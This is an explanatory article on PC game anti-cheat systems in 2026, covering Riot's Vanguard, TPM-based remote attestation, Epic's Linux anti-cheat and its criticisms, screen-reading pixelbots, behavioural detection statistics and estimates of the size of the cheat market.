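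Riot replied two days later with a photograph of cheating hardware spread around an office and the caption "congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight". PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) notes that Riot did not dispute any of ogisada's details. Many people took the joke to mean that Vanguard could permanently disable hardware, or even whole PCs. *Riot Games Denies Using Anti-Cheat Software That Bricks Hackers’ Computers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a backlash so large that Riot published a long explanation within a day.

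Riot wrote on 22 May that "Vanguard does not damage hardware or disable your devices." It said the photograph showed devices sold specifically for cheating in Valorant, not ordinary PC parts. The update made these devices useless for that game but did not affect anyone without one. Boukneter (2026), in *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices*, adds that Vanguard was enforcing the IOMMU's protection on accounts that Riot had identified as using DMA cards. If a card kept trying to read protected memory, the PC might report hardware faults or become unstable, which Riot described as the IOMMU's expected behaviour.

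Riot has not explained how Vanguard distinguished the cards from real disks. Tom's Hardware reported the prevailing theory, that the update enforced stricter IOMMU checks. This would fit how the hardware works. A real disk controller uses only the addresses its driver provides, so it can keep working under full remapping. A cheating card has to request other addresses to find the game, and the IOMMU blocks those requests however well the card imitates a disk.

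The evidence supports Riot's position that the cards were not damaged. Users cited by Tom's Hardware said that reinstalling Windows made the cards usable again, and the site called the claims of destroyed hardware somewhat misleading. Riot said that turning off the IOMMU would also restore them. Neither step would repair a broken card, so the PC's configuration must have been blocking them.

Riot's statement that Vanguard does not disable devices is harder to accept without qualification. Riot itself said that a blocked card would not work on that PC while the IOMMU's protection was on, even when no Riot game was running. Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026) reported that the owner could turn the protection off and use the card for something else, but then could not play Riot's games. Some people, including software developers and security researchers,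 have other uses for these cards.

Notebookcheck argued that Riot had no business remotely disabling users' hardware, even if they were using it to cheat, and expected Vanguard to block somebody's legitimate device sooner or later. None of these reports documented such a case. Because the cheating cards imitated disks, Vanguard might mistake a genuine disk for one. That could be more disruptive than a wrongful ban, since the disk's owner might lose access to their files or be unable to start Windows until they changed the firmware settings.

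## Proving to a server how a PC started, 2021 to December 2026

Secure Boot, virtualization-based security (VBS) and the IOMMU protect a game only while they are on, and the PC's owner can turn them off. An anti-cheat program can query Windows for their status, but a bootkit that has altered Windows can make it report that they are on. Game companies therefore need evidence that no software on the PC can rewrite. Since 2021 they have increasingly relied on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a record of how the PC started and signs it so that a remote server can check it.

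### A record that can only grow

A TPM is a small processor with its own memory, either on a separate chip on the motherboard or inside the PC's main processor. Windows can send it commands but cannot read its private keys, and neither can a cheat that has taken over Windows.

Several of the TPM's registers, which are small storage slots, hold a record of the start-up. They contain only zeros when the PC powers on. Each stage of the start-up then measures the next before running it, by calculating a hash of its code and sending the hash to the TPM. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a file, and changing even one byte of the file produces a completely different hash. The firmware measures the boot manager, and later stages measure the kernel and the drivers that start with Windows. Engineers call this measured boot. It lets all code run, unlike Secure Boot, which blocks code it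 does not accept. Whoever reads the record then judges whether the start-up was acceptable.

A register has room for only one value, so the TPM combines each new hash with the value already there:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Updating a register this way is called extending it. No command lets software set these registers to an arbitrary value, and they should return to zero only when the PC restarts.

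Suppose a PC loads a flawed driver that a cheat exploits, then an ordinary sound card driver. This example uses invented four-digit values in place of real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 hexadecimal digits.

| Event | Hash of the driver | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The PC powers on | None | 0000 |
| The flawed driver loads | 7c1e | H(0000 ‖ 7c1e) = a94f |
| The sound driver loads | 3b20 | H(a94f ‖ 3b20) = 51d8 |

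The PC also keeps an ordinary log that lists the drivers and their hashes in order. Anyone who has the log can repeat the calculation and should get 51d8. A cheat can delete the flawed driver's line from the log, but the calculation then becomes H(0000 ‖ 3b20), which might give e602, while the register still holds 51d8. Deleting the sound driver's line instead gives a94f, and swapping the two lines also gives a value that doesn't match.

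The cheat would therefore have to change the register to e602. It can only extend the register, so it needs some value x for which H(51d8 ‖ x) equals e602. With four-digit hashes, about 65,000 guesses would probably be enough. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical method, and guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. Returning the register to a94f to erase the record of the sound driver is just as hard. Unloading a driver from memory makes no difference, because the register still records that it loaded.

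A bootkit faces the same obstacle. Once running, it can falsify the measurements of everything that starts after it, but the previous stage has already put the bootkit's own hash into the register. The weak point is the first piece of firmware, which no earlier code has measured. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) explains that these measurements appeal to game companies because they let an anti-cheat program find out which code ran at start-up without running at start-up itself.

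### The quote and the endorsement key

The server has to read this record through software on the player's PC, which may be lying. It therefore asks for a quote, a copy of the register values that the TPM has signed with a private key. The whole exchange is called remote attestation. SLi (2025), in *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, outlines how it might work for a game:

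1. The PC asks to join, and the server replies with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce together.
3. The PC sends the server this quote, the log and a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer.
4. The server checks the signature and the nonce, then repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed value.
5. If everything matches, the server looks through the log for anything it will not accept.

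Without the nonce, a cheater could start the PC with no cheat loaded on Monday, save the quote, load a cheat on Tuesday and send Monday's quote again. The signature would still be valid. With the nonce, the server can reject the old quote because it does not contain the new nonce sent with Tuesday's request.

A valid signature shows only that somebody has a private key. A cheater could write a program that imitates a TPM, generates its own key and signs any record. The endorsement key, which the manufacturer puts into each TPM, guards against this. Its private half never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half. Garrett (2026), in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, explains that a server with a list of legitimate manufacturers can check this certificate and reject imitations. TPMs normally sign quotes with a second key. The server links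 this key to the endorsement key by encrypting a secret that the chip will release only if it holds both.

According to excors (2025), another LWN commenter, some cheats use a hypervisor to emulate a TPM and send the anti-cheat innocent-looking responses. The commenter also says Valorant was using attestation to some extent to catch these cheats. A forum comment is weak evidence of what Riot does, but the attack is plausible because it would work against any anti-cheat that accepted a TPM's responses without checking where they came from.

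Even a perfect quote doesn't show whether the code on the PC is safe. A flawed driver from a reputable company still has a correct hash, so someone must first work out which hashes the server should refuse.

### From Windows 11 to Black Ops 7

A game company can't demand a TPM until most of its players have one. Microsoft helped by requiring TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard, for Windows 11, which it released in October 2021. Riot then required Valorant players on Windows 11 to turn on both the TPM and Secure Boot. The rule did not cover Windows 10, so cheaters had a reason to stay on it. Koskinas adds that Windows 10 lacks some of the functions Vanguard uses to examine how programs communicate with drivers.

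Requiring players to turn on the TPM is weaker than remote attestation. If the anti-cheat only queries Windows to check whether the chip is present, an altered copy of Windows can falsely report that it is. In excors's view, Valorant used the TPM mainly to recognise the machines of banned players.

Microsoft was recommending the full exchange to game developers by November 2025. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's updated anti-cheating measures go far beyond Secure Boot* describes four measures that the company set out when Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, a shooter from one of its own studios, went on sale. They were the TPM, Secure Boot, VBS and remote attestation, in which a server, rather than a program on the PC, decides whether the PC is trustworthy.

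PC Gamer worried that this might cause false alarms, for instance when a player was running a tool to modify a single-player game. That depends on how the tool works. Measured boot records the code that starts the PC, so it does not include an ordinary program that the player opens later. A tool that installs its own driver might appear in the record, and a cautious company could refuse a driver it didn't recognise. The magazine also disliked sending more data to a remote server and wondered how much control over their machines players would have to give up.

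### The runtime driver report

Measured boot also misses much of what an anti-cheat most needs to detect. Windows loads some drivers as it starts and others later, when somebody plugs in a device or opens a program that needs one. Cheats usually load their flawed drivers later, so a PC could have a clean start-up record and a cheat in its kernel ten minutes afterwards.

Microsoft extended the record to cover these drivers. Windows 11 version 25H2 introduced the Runtime Driver Attestation Report, for which Windows measures each later driver into the TPM as it loads. Koskinas says Riot worked with Microsoft's Xbox operating-system security team on the Windows kernel changes it needed.

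An anti-cheat program can request the report without a kernel driver, and it supplies a 32-byte nonce with the request. The Secure Kernel, the part of Windows that VBS isolates from ordinary drivers, signs the report, and the program passes it to the company's server to check. Microsoft advises developers to repeat the request during play, since somebody could load a flawed driver in the middle of a match.

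This removes much of the reason to start the anti-cheat early. If a cheat's installer has loaded and unloaded a flawed driver before the anti-cheat starts, a memory search might find nothing, but the driver's name and hash are still in the report. If the cheat edits the list, the signature no longer matches. If it blocks the request, the server receives no report and can refuse the player.

Windows produces the report only when HVCI, the feature that checks kernel code before it runs, is on. Otherwise a cheat could run kernel code that Windows never loaded as a driver, and the report's list of drivers would be accurate but incomplete. Microsoft also requires a TPM 2.0, Secure Boot, VBS and the IOMMU. Without these protections, a bootkit could alter the Secure Kernel before it started, and a plug-in card might write to memory the report depends on. Two modes for driver developers must also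 be off. One makes Windows accept test signatures, which anyone can create, and the other lets a debugger control the kernel.

The report still can't expose a flaw that nobody has discovered. If a cheat uses an obscure driver that is on no blocklist, nothing about the driver's name in the report looks suspicious. A company that kept old reports could search them once somebody discovered the flaw, though Koskinas does not say whether Riot does this.

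He says the report contains no personal information because it lists only drivers' names and hashes. But those names can reveal what equipment a player owns and some of the software they have installed. This is probably not a new loss of privacy for Riot's players, since Dorner and Klausner had already found that Vanguard sent the company lists of loaded drivers.

### Vanguard's on-demand mode

With the new report, Vanguard no longer had to start with Windows on every PC. On 24 June 2026 Riot began letting players with sufficiently secure PCs switch to an on-demand mode, in which the driver starts with a Riot game and stops when the player leaves it.

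Riot calls the conditions Vanguard Pre-Check. There are six:

| Requirement | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Windows 11, version 25H2 or later | Produces the report of loaded drivers |
| Secure Boot | Blocks altered boot software |
| TPM 2.0 | Protects the record and identifies the PC |
| IOMMU | Keeps plug-in cards out of the game's memory |
| VBS | Isolates the Secure Kernel from other drivers |
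| HVCI | Checks kernel code before it runs |

Players who do nothing keep the old arrangement. Those who want to switch can click Vanguard's icon in the Windows taskbar for a list of the features still missing, with links to instructions. Most of these are firmware settings, which Riot can't turn on itself. Their names and menus differ between manufacturers, so Koskinas warned players to read the instructions for their own motherboard before changing anything.

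Roughly 34% of Riot's weekly players already met all six conditions and could use the mode at once. Another 3% had unsuitable hardware. Koskinas said the eligible share was growing by 1% to 2% a month. If he meant percentage points, half of all players would qualify between February and October 2027, but he expects the growth to slow. Riot will have to run both versions of Vanguard for years.

The exchange benefits Riot because cheaters can't easily join the secured group. Turning on all the security features would disable many of their cheats. Koskinas calls this voluntary "trust segmentation" and says that each percentage point of players who join frees the same share of his team's resources for other work. About two thirds of players are still outside the group, so being outside it is hardly suspicious. It will become more suspicious as that share shrinks.

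The mode also addresses a long-standing complaint that Vanguard runs all day on the PCs of people who may play for an hour. Players still have to install a kernel driver, and it has the same access as before while a game is running. The conditions may not stay optional for everyone. Koskinas wrote that Riot might add checks in future, and that it planned to keep them optional until players reached the most competitive ranks or used especially unusual devices.

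### Bans that follow the chip

The endorsement key also gives a company a good way to recognise a banned machine. Many other identifiers, such as a disk's serial number, reach the anti-cheat through Windows, so a cheat in the kernel can replace them with fake ones. A server can reject a fake endorsement key because it has no manufacturer's certificate. It can also reject a copy of the public half of somebody else's key, because the cheater's TPM can't answer a challenge that requires the private half. Reinstalling Windows does not change the key. Koskinas says that a player whose key Riot has banned must replace the TPM or, if the TPM is inside the processor, the processor.

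That difference greatly affects how easily a cheater can get round a ban. In August 2025 excors described cheaters who used a separate TPM and replaced it after each ban. Koskinas confirmed the problem in 2026. Manufacturers often no longer solder separate TPMs to the motherboard, and he estimated that getting round a ban takes $5 and ten minutes' work.

Riot therefore accepts only processor-based TPMs from accounts under VAN:Restriction, the system that makes suspicious players meet extra security requirements. Everyone else can use either kind of TPM, even for on-demand mode. According to Koskinas, most cheaters respond to a restriction by abandoning the account, which he assumes they had stolen. A player restricted by mistake may only need to change a firmware setting, because most recent processors include a TPM.

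A ban on a processor can also affect the wrong person, because people sell their processors. A German player bought a used AMD Ryzen 7 5800X3D through the classifieds site Kleinanzeigen in September 2026 and found that he could not play Valorant. Kotzer (2026), in *Valorant Player Banned Due To Previous CPU Owner’s Cheating Ways*, quotes his account on Reddit. The game had worked with his old processor. He said Riot told him it had banned the used one on 12 August because its previous owner had cheated with it. He also said that every other part of his PC was now on Riot's list, so replacing the processor again would not help.

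Koskinas disputed much of this in public. TechSpot's *A Riot ban followed a used Ryzen CPU to its new owner* reports that Riot could not find the player's support ticket. Koskinas said that Vanguard does not ban a whole PC because it contains one banned part, that each hardware ban covers a single game, and that a Valorant ban lasts at most four months. Under that limit, the player's ban would end by 12 December. He also said that Riot had seen fewer than a dozen inherited bans and that its support staff could reassess them.

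The two sides agree that a used part can carry a ban to its next owner. They disagree about whether the ban spreads, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the support ticket. Riot's figure may be too low, since it can include only the cases Riot knows about. Neither side specified which identifier was involved. The endorsement key of the processor's built-in TPM is a likely candidate, but the player mentioned only an ID or serial number.

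Morales (2026) points out in *Buying used CPUs can expose users to existing bans from anti-cheat engines* that buyers cannot check for a ban before they pay, and that some companies' bans are permanent. A time limit protects those buyers but also weakens the ban. Although the key in the chip never changes, a Valorant cheater can wait four months for the ban to end, or sell the processor and leave the buyer with the ban. Bans on shared PCs can also affect people who did not cheat. Koskinas said that Riot can recognise groups of machines in internet cafés, where it bans hardware only after several customers have cheated repeatedly.

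### Epic's plan for Linux

Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat has supported games made for Linux since 2014, and Windows games run on Linux through the compatibility programs Wine and Proton since 2021. Studios have to opt in, and many refused because Easy Anti-Cheat protected their games less well on Linux. Epic itself kept Fortnite off Linux for this reason. Rudra (2026) notes in *Epic Games Wants Linux Gamers. It's Rebuilding EAC For Fortnite* that Ubisoft had recently blocked its fighting game For Honor on Linux, saying it could not protect the game properly there.

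Anyone is free to download the Linux kernel's source code, alter it and run the result, and an altered kernel can return false information to any anti-cheat running on top of it. Adding an anti-cheat driver, as on Windows, would not solve this, because the driver would run inside the altered kernel.

On 14 October 2026 Epic announced a replacement, EAC Linux v2, that does not use a kernel driver. A background service runs only while a protected game is open. Epic also loads eBPF programs, small programs that the Linux kernel runs inside itself after checking that they are safe. These programs can watch for tampering and control which other programs can access the game's memory, much as the callbacks of a Windows anti-cheat driver do.

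These programs can be trusted only if the kernel that runs them can be, so Epic uses the TPM to check the kernel. The firmware and the boot manager must measure what they load, and an organisation on Epic's list must have signed the kernel and any extra modules. Secure Boot alone would not be enough, because Linux users can add their own keys to the firmware and sign an altered kernel. The signed record shows which keys the PC used.

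*CachyOS adds Easy Anti-Cheat Linux v2 support with a signed kernel* (Rob, 2026) lists the remaining conditions, most of which stop the owner from changing an approved kernel after it has started. Linux must run in "lockdown" mode, which prevents even the administrator from loading unsigned modules or writing to physical memory. The owner must also disable kexec, a feature that starts a new kernel without restarting the PC. According to the Russian news report *Epic Games переделывает античит и планирует обеспечить запуск Fortnite под линуксом* (2026), kexec skips the normal startup stages. The TPM's record would then still describe the approved kernel while a different one was running. Desktop PCs also need a fully active IOMMU.

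Epic's software checks all this when the player opens a protected game. According to Rudra, a player who fails the check gets an error message, not a ban. That matters on Linux, where people commonly modify the kernel as a hobby.

The conditions are still awkward for many enthusiasts. Lockdown rejects the drivers that some Linux systems compile on the user's PC, because nobody on Epic's list has signed them. CachyOS, a version of Linux popular with gamers, responded in November with a second kernel that its developers sign, along with signed drivers for Nvidia graphics cards and some other equipment. Players choose this kernel from the start-up menu for protected games and use their normal one otherwise. Rob warns people who also have Windows on the PC that changing the Secure Boot keys changes the TPM's measurements, which can interfere with disk encryption that uses the TPM to unlock the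 drive.

The new kernel could not pass Epic's check when it came out because Epic had not yet added CachyOS's key to its list. This is close to Schoen's 2003 fear that a company able to verify the software on a remote PC could also dictate it. Epic controls the list for now, but says it wants to make the list open source and will accept proposed additions. In the long run, Epic says it would prefer operating systems to isolate games from tampering while keeping players' data out of reach of both the game company and the anti-cheat. Attempts to build such a system with virtual machines have not caught on.

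Epic released a beta of Fortnite for Linux on 2 December. Epic Games' *EAC Linux v2 Brings Fortnite to Linux in Beta* (2026) credits the maintainers of six versions of Linux, including CachyOS, Fedora and Ubuntu, with making the release possible. Valve's handheld Steam Deck can't run the game because the device does not support the Secure Boot features Epic requires.

### Garrett's objection

The day after Epic announced its plan, Matthew Garrett, who develops security software and firmware for Linux, published an objection to its central step. The server's checks establish that a genuine TPM signed the quote, but not that this TPM measured the PC running the game.

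A cheater with access to the hardware can exploit the difference. If they can get a genuine TPM to sign the record of an unaltered start-up, they can run an altered kernel and still pass. The manufacturer's certificate is valid, the log matches the registers, and the nonce is fresh because the TPM has just signed it. Epic's eBPF programs might detect a problem, but they run inside the altered kernel, which can feed them false data.

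Extending a register still prevents a cheater from removing a driver from the record by calculation. But the record's link to a particular PC depends on how the hardware is assembled, and the cheater can reassemble it. Garrett argues that remote attestation works poorly on PCs when the verifier can't link a specific TPM to a specific machine. An employer can make that link by recording each laptop's endorsement key before issuing the laptop. Epic first encounters a player's PC when the player connects to its server, so it must rely on the PC to identify its TPM.

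Garrett was analysing a published design and did not report testing it. He estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $20 and said cheaters might not bother, though that would surprise him. If Epic caught a cheater by other means, such as suspicious play detected by its server, it could ban the TPM, and the cheater would need another. "From a practical level, this may be sufficient," Garrett wrote, though he called the result "not great" at a technical level.

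A new TPM costs $20, which is little in a market where people pay up to $240 a month for a cheat. But a cheater has to buy another after every ban, along with a new account, which for League of Legends cost about $2 in 2024. Whether this deters anyone depends on how quickly Epic detects cheaters who have passed the start-up check, because the expense is small for someone who is banned only once a year.

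A rule like Riot's, which accepts only processor-based TPMs from suspicious accounts, would make cheating still more expensive. A TPM's certificate identifies its manufacturer, so a server can refuse the cheap separate chips. But the rule would not prove that the processor that signed the quote is the one running the game. Garrett wrote about Epic's Linux software, but his argument applies to PCs in general, including those running Windows games that rely on a TPM's quote.

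Epic does not appear to have answered him publicly. In its October announcement, Epic had said that the requirements would change as developers and Linux maintainers commented on them. It had promised protection "much closer to par with Windows", not a complete defence. Epic plans to offer the system to other studios only after testing it in Fortnite.

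## Screen-reading cheats and how much cheating remains in 2026

Even if Epic answered Garrett's objection and every player's PC could prove that it was running unmodified software, a cheater could still use a pixelbot, which finds opponents in the picture on the screen and then moves the mouse or fires. It uses the same picture an honest player sees, but reacts faster and aims better than a person can.

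### From a picture to a mouse movement

Koskinas divides pixelbots into internal and external. An internal pixelbot is a script on the gaming PC, often written in Python, that copies the picture and sends mouse commands through Windows. An external one sends its commands through a microcontroller, a small programmable chip that plugs into a USB port and identifies itself as an ordinary mouse. The cheater can also send a copy of the video signal to a second computer, which finds the target and tells the microcontroller what mouse movements to send, so that the gaming PC runs no cheat software.

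The simplest pixelbots search for a colour. Valorant draws a coloured outline around opponents to make them easier to see, which also makes them easy for a program to find. More capable pixelbots use an image-recognition model to pick out a head or body.

Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees from left to right. These numbers, and those below, are only an illustration.

1. The program finds a head 80 pixels to the right of the crosshair and 20 pixels above it.
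2. It converts those distances to angles. A 90-degree view has the same geometry as a flat picture 960 pixels from the eye, so the head is arctan(80/960) = 4.8 degrees to the right and arctan(20/960) = 1.2 degrees up.
3. It divides each angle by the amount the view turns for one step of the mouse. At 0.02 degrees a step, it needs about 238 steps right and 60 up.
4. The microcontroller sends those steps as a series of small movements, followed by a click.

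At 60 frames a second, a screen-reading cheat gets a new picture every 17 milliseconds. A person usually takes about 200 milliseconds just to react to what they see.

A triggerbot is simpler because the player does the aiming. The program checks the pixels around the crosshair and clicks when an opponent appears there. Koskinas says pixelbots can be extremely effective in Valorant, where a player dies after very few hits, so firing first often decides the fight.

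Some devices alter a player's input without reading the screen. GamesBeat's *Call of Duty beefs up Ricochet anti-cheat to detect unapproved devices* names the Cronus Zen and the XIM Matrix, which players use on both consoles and PCs. Such a device can pull the aim down as much as a gun's recoil pushes it up. Ricochet, Call of Duty's anti-cheat system, gained new detections for these devices in 2026, before that year's ranked play began.

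### Why protecting memory does not help

A pixelbot needs only the opponents that the player is supposed to see, so it would work just as well if nobody could read the game's memory. It also works when the server withholds hidden positions, as Riot's Fog of War does and as Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, does with a system it calls server culling.

The game has to display opponents in a form that people can recognise, and a good enough image-recognition model can find what a person can. Changing the colour of the opponents' outlines would defeat a crude script for a while. If a company encrypted the picture all the way to the monitor, a cheater could still point a camera at the screen.

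Anti-cheat software has a similar problem with the mouse. A USB mouse reports movements and clicks, but the reports don't prove that a hand produced them. The software can look for a script on the PC or for a microcontroller with suspicious identifiers. But a cheat developer can copy the identifiers of a real mouse, just as makers of memory-reading cards copy those of real network cards. A manufacturer could build a mouse that signs its reports, but a cheater could then use a machine to move it. Koskinas mentions a mechanical arm playing Valorant as something Riot would have to keep out of human competition.

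Protecting memory still limits cheaters, because a player who switches from a wallhack to a pixelbot can no longer see enemies through walls or track them around the map. Koskinas nevertheless names pixelbots as his team's next problem as more players move to secured PCs.

### Judging the play itself

The remaining defence is to look for cheating in the server's own record of the player's actions. A company can use that record to measure how soon a player fires after an opponent appears, how the crosshair moves and how many shots hit. A triggerbot that always fires 20 milliseconds after an opponent reaches the crosshair will soon stand out.

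*Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a paper on detecting cheats in shooters, argues that cheaters are easier to detect on the server because they have to outperform other players to win. But a poor player may be happy just to play like a good one, and the pixelbot's developer can add delays and occasional misses to make that believable. Collins and colleagues expect cheat developers to adapt to behavioural detection in this way, as they did when they made aimbots imitate natural aiming.

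A company must then decide how suspicious a player has to look before it bans them. Riot found cheaters in about 0.7% of its ranked PC matches. A Valorant match normally has ten players, so one cheater in each affected match would mean 70 cheaters per 100,000 player slots. The table applies two invented detectors to those slots. The first catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of honest players. The second catches only 30% but wrongly flags one honest player in 100,000.

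| Detector | Cheaters caught | Cheaters missed | Honest players flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 63 | 7 | 999 |
| Cautious | 21 | 49 | 1 |

About 94% of the players the sensitive detector flags are honest, even though it sounds accurate. Even the cautious detector would be a problem if it judged each match separately, because an honest player would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly banned over 1,000 matches. Combining evidence from many matches can reduce both kinds of error, but the cheater keeps playing while the evidence is collected.

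Riot uses automatic behavioural bans mainly for the easiest cases. Koskinas says the company's server-side detection for Valorant mostly removes "ragehackers", who cheat without trying to hide it. When the evidence is less certain, Riot can impose a VAN:Restriction, which makes the player turn on more security features but lets an honest player keep playing. Activision also bans automatically and reviews those bans, according to GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026).

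Training a good detector is expensive. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (2025) found that the best research results often depend on large collections of matches with the cheaters already labelled, and on cheats and game rules that stay much the same. A new weapon changes what normal play looks like, and a cheat developer can change an aimbot's movements at any time. Smaller studios often can't keep up, so they buy a general anti-cheat service or use simple rules.

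### Anti-cheat strength and the price of cheats

Cheat sellers' prices provide evidence about anti-cheat that doesn't come from anti-cheat companies. Collins and colleagues began with the 13 most popular player-versus-player shooters on PC. They dropped Escape from Tarkov because its heavy penalties for losing made it hard to compare with the others, and PUBG because they could not separate its PC players from its mobile players.

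Between September and December 2023 they tested the anti-cheat in the remaining 11 games with 14 experiments, such as altering game files, injecting code, attaching a debugger and trying to get unsigned code into the kernel. They ran each experiment both in the game's menu and during matches, and recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked it, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing. They ranked the games by how much the anti-cheat stopped and how severely it responded, then converted the ranks to scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

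The researchers collected prices from 21 cheat sites and averaged them for each game. They also followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to measure how often each cheat was available. The table lists the games from the strongest anti-cheat to the weakest.

| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average availability of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 70% |
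| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 88% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 74% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 86% |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 100%, from one cheat |
| Battlefield 1 | Mainly on the server | 98% |

(Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2 tied.)

To compare strength with price, the researchers calculated a correlation coefficient:

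r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a game's anti-cheat score, y is its average cheat price, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages across all the games. The result is 1 if prices rise in a straight line with the scores, −1 if they fall in a straight line, and 0 if there is no such relationship. It came to 0.948, so the scores account for about 90% of the variation in average prices. The correlation between anti-cheat score and cheat availability was −0.765. The number of people playing a game had almost no relationship with price, with a correlation of −0.101.

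This strongly supports the view that good anti-cheat makes cheats more expensive, probably because developers have to do more work and spend more time repairing their cheats after updates. When The Finals received a small update, half the cheats the researchers were watching became unavailable within a day. After a later update, five cheats disappeared for two to seven days, then returned.

Still, 11 games is a small sample, and several share an anti-cheat product. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run commercial cheats in live matches, so their results understate the strength of systems that work mainly by recognising known cheats. They also left out cheating hardware and behavioural detection. Cheat prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on the developer's costs, and players of one game may care more about their rank than players of another.

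Judging whether cheats are available depends on the sellers' honesty. 3DM's *不只出售外挂* (2026) reports that, according to Activision, developers whose cheats stay blocked for a long time sometimes tell customers that they have a cold, are having surgery or have been in a traffic accident.

High prices also don't measure how many people cheat. A price of $100 a month might drive most customers away, or a smaller group of determined cheaters might pay it.

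The study only partly supports the idea that anti-cheat has to run in the kernel. The two strongest systems do, but Overwatch 2 scored well without a kernel driver, partly because it banned quickly and required a new phone number for each account. Cheats for it were also expensive. Warzone's Ricochet has a kernel driver but detected none of the kernel experiments, and at the time it didn't ban hardware. Activision has since become much stricter, and reported more than 70,000 new hardware bans in August 2026.

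### What Riot counted in 2026

A cheater appears in 0.7% of ranked matches across Valorant and League of Legends, or about one in 143. If cheaters were spread evenly, someone who played ten ranked matches a week would meet one about every 14 weeks.

Koskinas sorts these matches by the method the cheater was using when Riot banned them. Kernel cheats are the most common. Internal cheats, which load code into the game itself, account for less than about 10% because Vanguard blocks or quickly detects them, and few customers come back. Memory-reading cards, pixelbots and bootkits make up much of the rest.

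Two other groups make the shares less exact. In the first, cheaters damaged the anti-cheat session so badly, often while trying to get round a hardware ban or a security requirement, that Riot could not tell what they were running. In the second, the server identified cheaters from their play alone, which doesn't always show which method they used.

Koskinas says kernel cheats lead because they are convenient. Memory-reading cards and pixelbots usually require extra hardware, while a kernel cheat is a download. A kernel cheat can also reveal hidden positions, which a pixelbot can't. Riot's efforts to block vulnerable drivers have made kernel cheating harder but not yet less attractive than the alternatives.

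Riot now finds a record number of distinct cheats, which Koskinas attributes to coding agents. This does not necessarily mean there are more cheaters, because an agent can write a separate cheat for each user, where one commercial product might once have served hundreds. Koskinas left Python scripts that search for colours out of the count because they were too numerous and too crude to be worth including, although they are what AI tools most often produce for Valorant. Vanguard watches the ways into the kernel, which doesn't work on pixelbots because they don't need to enter it.

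All these figures include only the cheaters Riot detected. The missing part could be large even if Riot catches most cheaters, because those it misses keep playing. Suppose Riot catches 90 of 100 cheaters after ten matches each and never notices the other ten, who play 500 matches each. If no two cheaters meet, cheating affects 5,900 matches, but Riot counts only 900 of them, about 15%. Nobody outside the company can say how close this invented example is to the truth. Players who use wallhacks carefully, or pixelbots with human-like delays, are the most likely to be missing from the count.

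Activision's figures have the same limitation. It said nearly 99% of matches were free of cheaters by the end of the 2025 test period for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, and that it detected the typical cheater after three matches. PC Gamer suggested readers might have concerns about the 99% figure. In February 2026, Activision (2026) said only that the "vast majority" of matches since the game's release had been free of cheaters. The two companies' rates, about 1% and 0.7%, are not directly comparable because the first covers a short public test and the second covers ranked matches in two different games. Neither company has published an estimate of how many cheaters it misses.

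### The $8.5 billion estimate

In September 2026 Activision published an estimate that the cheat business takes in about $8.5 billion a year worldwide. The estimate covers many games besides Call of Duty. TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026) attributes it to Intorqa, which supplies game publishers with intelligence about cheats, and gives the full range as $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion.

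SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports that Intorqa based its figure on cheat prices and publishers' ban totals for 15 games, and on 70 marketplaces and their visitor numbers. Intorqa estimated that cheat subscriptions bring in $3.5 billion and that another $5 billion comes from related services, such as disguising a banned PC's hardware and "boosting", in which somebody raises a customer's rank for them.

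The subscription estimate looks high. Intorqa puts the average price of common cheats at $34 a month, or $408 a year, so $3.5 billion would require about 8.6 million year-round subscriptions. Publishers banned an average of 413,000 players a month across the 15 games. Even if all of those players were paying customers, that is fewer than one subscriber in 20 each month. This is possible, but it would mean that publishers miss most cheaters for long periods.

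Collins and colleagues reached a far lower figure, $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. They multiplied the number of visits to each of 80 sites by the site's average price, and assumed that between 0.7% and 4% of visits led to a purchase, a standard range for online shops. Intorqa's subscription estimate is about 48 times the top of their range. It covers more, including mobile games and large online role-playing games, while Collins and colleagues left out Asian sites and sales through forums. But shooters and battle royale games alone make up 61% of Intorqa's estimate, or about $2.1 billion, which is still 29 times the top of the range.

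One court case allows a check on the lower estimate. Payment records showed that the site Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for the shooter Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the researchers' method would have predicted at most 3,699. The method therefore underestimated sales in this case, but by far less than a factor of 29. The cheat business is clearly worth tens of millions of dollars a year and probably more, but the evidence for billions is weak. Intorqa also benefits if publishers believe the problem is large.

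Cheat products are hard to count. Developers often sell through vendors and resellers, and one cheat may appear under several names (Kicevski, 2026, *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight Against an $8.5 Billion Cheat Economy*). This can make the market look larger and more varied than it is.

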